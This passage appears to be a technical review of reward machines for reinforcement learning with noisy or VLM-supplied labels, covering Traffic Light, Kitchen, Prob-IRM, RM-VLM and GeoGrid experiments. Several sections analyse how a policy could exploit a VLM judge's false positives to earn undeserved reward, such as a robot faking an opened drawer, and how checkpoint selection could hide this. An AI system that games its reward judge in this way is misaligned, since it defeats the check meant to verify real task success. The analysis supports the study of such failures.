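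Since the car received the true penalty for every red light it ran, this was a failure of memory. The training settings suggest how a faulty memory could lead the policy to run red lights despite the penalty. PPO evaluates an action using both the rewards that follow and an estimate of the rewards still to come. In this study, an unexpected penalty $k$ steps after an action counted with a weight of $(0.97 \times 0.95)^k$, which is about 0.2 for a delay of 20 steps, so the rest of the penalty's effect had to come through the estimate. But under Naive tracking, a blind crossing on red leaves the same machine state as a legal crossing, so the estimate may have been the same for both. The policy's own recurrent memory could have recorded the reversing, but evidently this was not enough.

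### A cleaner that stays in the foyer

In the Kitchen task, a robot starts in the foyer of a house and may leave only when the dishes are clean, the stove is wiped and the bin is empty. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot can find out only by entering the kitchen. The reward machine has a state for each of the eight combinations of finished chores, plus a terminal state, and gives a reward of 1 if the robot leaves when all three chores are done. Opening the kitchen door reduces the reward by 0.05, as does doing each chore.

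From the foyer, even an ideal labelling function can only give each chore a probability of 1/3 at every step. Independent Belief Updating treats each estimate as new evidence, as it did with repeated digs in one cell, so after $t$ steps it assigns a probability of $1-(2/3)^t$ to a given chore being done.

| Steps in the foyer | Belief that a given chore is done | Belief that all three are done |
|---|---|---|
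| 1 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The correct values stay the same as in the first row, because waiting in the foyer cleans nothing. The trained robot often never entered the kitchen. Cleaning even the dirtiest kitchen would have earned about 0.8 before discounting, while waiting earned nothing, so the true reward gave the robot no reason to stay out. However, after a long wait the policy receives almost the same belief as it would after doing all three chores, so its memory no longer shows that work is left.

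Naive tracking, which had failed the traffic light task, solved this one. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of already being done, which is less than one half, so Naive tracking treats every chore as undone and the robot goes into the kitchen. The assumption is often wrong, but it sends the robot to the only place where it can find out which chores are done. If the chance were 2/3, Naive tracking would start by assuming that every chore was done, and the robot might leave without looking. Temporal Dependency Modelling, which predicts the machine state from the whole history, learned both tasks about as well as an agent with the true labels.

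Li and colleagues used both tasks in 2022, also with rewards defined by the true labels. They trained the labelling function alongside the policy, whereas the 2024 version started from recorded episodes. As in 2024, Naive tracking learned nothing useful on Traffic Light, and neither did Independent Belief Updating on Kitchen. The 2022 paper describes these methods as tending "to exploit errors in their own model". This is a broader meaning of "exploit" than earning reward from a judge's wrong verdicts, which neither study allowed. The 2024 paper lists training without true rewards as future work.

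### GPT-4o as the labelling function

Li and colleagues also tested whether a VLM could label the Traffic Light task without training for it. They drew the grid as a colour picture in which a red triangle represented the car, and asked GPT-4o to name the colour of the triangle's cell in one word. The test used 100 recorded episodes from a random policy. They scored each step by the logarithm of the probability that the tracking method gave to the true machine state. Naive tracking puts all its probability on one state, so it scored 0 when it was right and −4.6, a floor the researchers set, when it was wrong.

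With both Naive tracking and Independent Belief Updating, GPT-4o's labels worked nearly as well as those of a network trained on true labels, and much better than those of an untrained network. However, GPT-4o only had to answer an easy question about the colour of a cell in a simple drawing. The test also used a random driver rather than a policy trained on GPT-4o's answers, so the driver had no tendency to seek out images that GPT-4o gets wrong.

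### Learning the machine from noisy labels

The agents in these experiments received a correct machine. Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, has to work one out from episodes, so a wrong label can become part of the task's rules and affect every later episode. The method works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and Bayes' rule turns each sensor reading into a probability that a proposition is true.
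2. For every episode, the program draws several possible label sequences by tossing a weighted coin for each proposition at each step. It then removes empty labels and immediate repeats.
3. It marks each sequence as a success, a dead end or unfinished, according to how the episode really ended. The opening parts of finished episodes serve as further unfinished examples.
4. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, searches for the machine with the lowest score. The score is the length of the rules plus a penalty for every example that the machine gets wrong. Rare sequences carry small penalties because they are more likely to be noise.
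5. The agent trains with this machine until an episode appears to contradict it, and the search then starts again.

The task with the coffee machine and the office shows why the search has to tolerate contradictions. With the sensors described earlier, which are right 99% of the time, a coffee detection is real with probability 0.65. An office detection is real with probability only 0.48, because the grid has two coffee machines but one office. If an episode visits both places and both sensors respond, the sampled sequences divide as follows, leaving aside false readings elsewhere:

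| Sampled sequence | Share |
|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | 31% |
| Coffee only | 34% |
| Office only | 17% |
| Neither | 18% |

The program marks all of them as successes because the episode succeeded, and the most common one suggests that coffee alone is enough. Episodes in which the agent gets coffee but never reaches the office provide evidence against this, because they produce the same sequence marked as unfinished.

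As the policy improves, it produces fewer such episodes and mostly repeats one successful route. Prob-IRM therefore adds examples generated from the current machine, so that the next search still uses information from earlier episodes. This could also preserve a mistaken rule until enough new episodes contradict it.

Across a range of noise levels, agents with machines learned in this way did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, and better than agents whose only memory was a recurrent network. Prob-IRM receives the true outcome of each episode, which would reveal a policy that had learned to trigger the labels without doing the task. But searching for a new machine might not solve the problem, because no machine can distinguish a faked episode from a real one with the same labels.

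### A machine from a language model, labels from a VLM

RM-VLM replaces both the handwritten reward machine and labelling function. A language model reads the descriptions of all the tasks in an environment and lists the propositions they require. For each task, it then writes small machines for the independent parts, and a program combines them.

Parac and Ardon tested this step in 120 runs with Google's Gemma-4-31B, which also served as the VLM. In 114 runs, the machine accepted the same label sequences as one written by an expert, and in the other six it was malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were correct. When the task was not split and the model had to write one machine for all of it, the model failed every time on three of the four robot tasks. The policies described below used the expert's machines, so mistakes from this step do not affect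 their results.

The robot tasks take place in OGBench-Scene, which resembles the drawer example. A simulated arm faces a drawer, a window, a cube, and two buttons that lock and unlock the drawer and the window. The VLM answered questions about one proposition at a time for every tenth image of the recordings. Each question came with two reference images, one where the proposition was true and one where it was false. The false positive rates below are calculated from the precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and the other figures that Parac and Ardon report. The last column gives the factor by which a positive verdict should multiply the odds that the proposition is true.

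| Proposition | True positive rate | False positive rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98% | 1.4% | 70 |
| Window unlocked | 96% | 1.9% | 50 |
| Cube inside the drawer | 98% | 0.5% | 200 |
| Drawer open | 90% | 33% | 2.7 |
| Window fully open | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The locks show their state by colour, and the VLM reads them well. Its verdict on the open window carries almost no information.

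### How the filter uses error rates and physical preconditions

RM-VLM keeps a belief over machine states and updates it with a filter that combines the verdicts with other knowledge. Let $\tilde u_{t-1}(u)$ be the belief in machine state $u$ at the previous step, $\hat L_{t-1}$ the judge's labels, and $\sigma$ a set of propositions that might really hold. The new belief is

$$\tilde u_t(u') \propto \sum_{u,\,\sigma} \tilde u_{t-1}(u)\; P(\sigma \mid u)\; \mathbf{1}\big[\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'\big]\; P(\hat L_{t-1} \mid \sigma),$$

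rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The last factor is the probability that the judge returns these labels when $\sigma$ is the truth. It comes from the judge's true and false positive rates, which Parac and Ardon measured for each proposition on a set of labelled recordings.

The factor $P(\sigma \mid u)$ describes which propositions can hold in each machine state. In one example, an agent on a grid has to reach a red object. Every object has both a colour and a shape, so "red" cannot hold by itself. Suppose the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and returns "red" with no shape. Naive tracking would record the task as done, but the filter assigns 94% of the belief to the initial state. If the judge returns "red" and "circle" together, the belief that the task is done rises to 84%.

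The machines also include physical preconditions that the task description leaves out. For example, a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so the machine gets an extra state for "unlocked". A false "open" then cannot advance the machine while the drawer is locked. These measures work best against isolated errors. A policy that found a position in which the judge wrongly returned both "red" and "circle" would still get the 84%, and the precondition would not stop a robot that unlocks the drawer and then fakes opening it.

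The belief is also used to compute the reward. At each step, the policy receives the change in the expected total reward from the machine's transitions so far. If later labels make a transition less likely to have happened, the policy loses the corresponding reward. Unlike Prob-IRM's similar reward, this one works for any rewards on the machine's transitions.

### Success with and without the filter

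Parac and Ardon trained the robot policies offline on a fixed set of 1,000 recordings, a million steps in all, of an arm playing with the objects. They calculated the rewards from the VLM's labels and used implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm. When they tested the policies, a small network trained to reproduce the VLM's labels supplied the labels for the belief. The table gives true success rates, averaged over five training runs.

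| Task | Imitating the recordings | Naive tracking | Independent Belief Updating | RM-VLM's filter | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 60% | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 9% | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 4% | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Cube in the drawer, window open | 1% | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

All three tracking methods came close to the result with true labels on the task of putting the cube in the drawer, which depends on the best label. On the first task, policies with Naive tracking did no better than a policy that only imitated the recordings, while policies with the filter did as well as those with true labels.

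That result is surprising, because the verdict on the window provides so little information. The accurate lock labels and the order of the steps probably supply much of what is missing. The recordings may also help, since imitation alone succeeded 60% of the time. A policy that has learned to unlock the drawer and the window may often go on to open them simply because the arm did so in the recordings.

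On these robot tasks, the Naive and Independent Belief Updating runs used simpler machines without the extra states such as "unlocked". The improvement from 59% to 98% therefore combines the effects of the filter and the richer machine, and the comparison doesn't separate them.

Closing and locking is the only task that requires the judge to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window. With the filter, IQL succeeded 53% of the time on this task, far below its result with the true labels. When Parac and Ardon trained on the same rewards with flow Q-learning, an algorithm designed for continuous movements, success rose to 92%. The rewards therefore contained enough information to learn the task, and IQL's lower score cannot be entirely due to the labels. However, flow Q-learning did worse than IQL on both cube tasks, with 61% and 47% success.

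### Labels flipped at random

Parac and Ardon varied the error rate directly in GeoGrid, an 8 × 8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. Because the VLM labelled GeoGrid almost perfectly, they started from the true labels and flipped each one with a fixed probability, both in the training recordings and when they tested the policy. In the Logic task, the agent has to visit all six objects, first the red ones, then the blue ones, then the green ones. In the Safety task, it has to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and avoid every triangle.

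| Labels flipped | Logic, Naive | Logic, filter | Safety, Naive | Safety, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84% | 91% | 82% | 90% |
| 2% | 55% | 79% | 70% | 85% |
| 5% | 16% | 52% | 42% | 79% |

With 2% of labels flipped, Naive tracking ended with the wrong machine state in 46% of Logic episodes and 37% of Safety episodes. Its success rate on Logic was 55%, close to the 54% of episodes in which the machine state stayed correct. This suggests that most of the loss came from errors that the automaton carried forward during the test, rather than from a policy that had learned the wrong task. At the same error rate, the success rate of Independent Belief Updating on Logic fell to zero. This method uses no information about which propositions can hold in each state, so its belief spread over too many states.

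Parac and Ardon also gave the filter the wrong error rates on the Logic task. At a true error rate of 2%, assuming half that rate did not lower success, and assuming twice that rate lowered it only from 79% to 77%. At 5%, assuming twice the true rate reduced success from 52% to zero, because the filter's belief became too vague to learn from. Underestimating the errors, as a filter would if a policy had learned to cause more of them, did no harm in this test. But the true rate was only twice the assumed one, and a policy that stays in a position where the labels are wrong can raise it much further. Random flips are also equally common everywhere on the grid, so no policy can increase them by going to a particular place.

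### Asking about the whole task

The alternative to a machine is to give the VLM the full instruction. Parac and Ardon tried two versions. In the first, the VLM judged whether the task was complete, and a success earned the reward. In the second, it estimated progress from frames in shuffled order. RM-VLM did better than both on all 12 tasks. Four of them, including one in which the agent picks up objects in a simulated 3D room, show the range:

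| Task | Verdict on the whole task | Progress on the whole task | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green, then blue triangle | 14% | 31% | 100% |
| Robot: open the drawer and window | 73% | 63% | 98% |
| Robot: put the cube in the drawer | 2% | 6% | 87% |
| 3D room: a ball, a box, then another ball | 44% | 38% | 93% |

On tasks with a required order, memory seems to be the main advantage. The grid looks the same before and after the agent visits an object, so an image can't show which steps are complete. To test this, Parac and Ardon measured the rank correlation between the VLM's progress estimates and the true order of the frames when the task was to reach a triangle and then a circle. The correlation was 0.54 with ordinary images and 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow. It reached 0.99 when the VLM's own labels marked where the first step ended and the VLM estimated progress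 on each step separately. For a task with two alternatives and no order ("reach a red object or a triangle"), dividing the question raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.94.

Memory cannot explain the large difference on the cube task, since a single image shows whether the cube is in the drawer. The difference may come from the form of the question or the additional guidance from the machine's rewards. RM-VLM also had advantages over the other methods, including an expert's machine and measured error rates. On the grid, Naive tracking succeeded at least 95% of the time on every task without the error rates, so they were not essential there.

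### Why the policies had little chance to exploit the VLM

Exploitation requires that the labels determine the reward, which they do in RM-VLM but did not in the Traffic Light and Kitchen experiments. However, the policy learns offline, so it cannot try a new movement and discover that the judge accepts it. It can only learn to prefer recorded movements that earned undeserved reward. The false positive rate for the open window was 30%, so the recordings must have contained many such movements. Success rates and label accuracy on the recordings do not show whether the trained policies produced false positives more often than the recorded arm did. The 53% result on closing and locking could partly reflect exploitation, or the noisy reward may have made the task harder to learn.

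Parac and Ardon's way of choosing which policies to report could also hide exploitation. During each robot run, they measured the policy's true success at up to 50 points, then tested the best version on 200 new episodes. This is a reasonable way to find the best policy the method can produce. But if a policy began to exploit the VLM late in training and its true success fell, they would have tested an earlier version.

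Policies were trained online, by trial and error, only on GeoGrid. Querying the VLM at every step would have been too expensive, so a small network trained to reproduce its labels replaced it. PPO then trained the policies for 10 million steps. They did as well as policies from a variant of Ground-Compose-Reinforce, which used a network trained on true labels.

PPO had almost no errors to find in this online test. GeoGrid has 10 fixed layouts and 64 cells, and an image shows only the layout and the agent's position, so no policy can produce more than 640 different images. The 46,890 recorded steps cover each image about 70 times on average. The network's accuracy on the recordings rounded to 100%, higher than that of the VLM whose labels it had learned from. About 5% of the VLM's positive verdicts were wrong, but those mistakes were apparently inconsistent enough for the network to average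 them out.

This treatment would not remove a consistent mistake. In OGBench-Scene, 64% of the trained network's positive verdicts on the open drawer were correct, compared with 56% for the VLM it learned from. For the open window, the share was about 42% for both. If PPO had trained the robot arm online against this network, the policy would have had many errors to exploit and could also have produced new images.

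### Related systems

Other systems share parts of this design, and Parac and Ardon describe several of them. T²-VLM, from *Training-Free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), derives rewards from a VLM and uses a Bayesian filter to track which subgoals are complete. It also combines verdicts over time instead of trusting each one alone. If the filter treated repeated verdicts on similar images as independent, it would become overconfident in the same way as the robot in the foyer.

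*Visual Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, 2023) represents the reward machine as a probabilistic automaton, so uncertainty about the labels makes the machine's state uncertain too. Li and colleagues compare its method to Independent Belief Updating, so it may share the weakness that appeared in the Kitchen task. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) extended Visual Reward Machines to tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually reach the door, and never touch the wall". Their experiments used simple two-dimensional environments.

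In *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2024), a language model writes an automaton and an image detector evaluates its propositions. The automaton controls the agent directly, without a learned policy. A wrong label can still send the agent to the wrong step, but no training reinforces the behaviour that caused the error.
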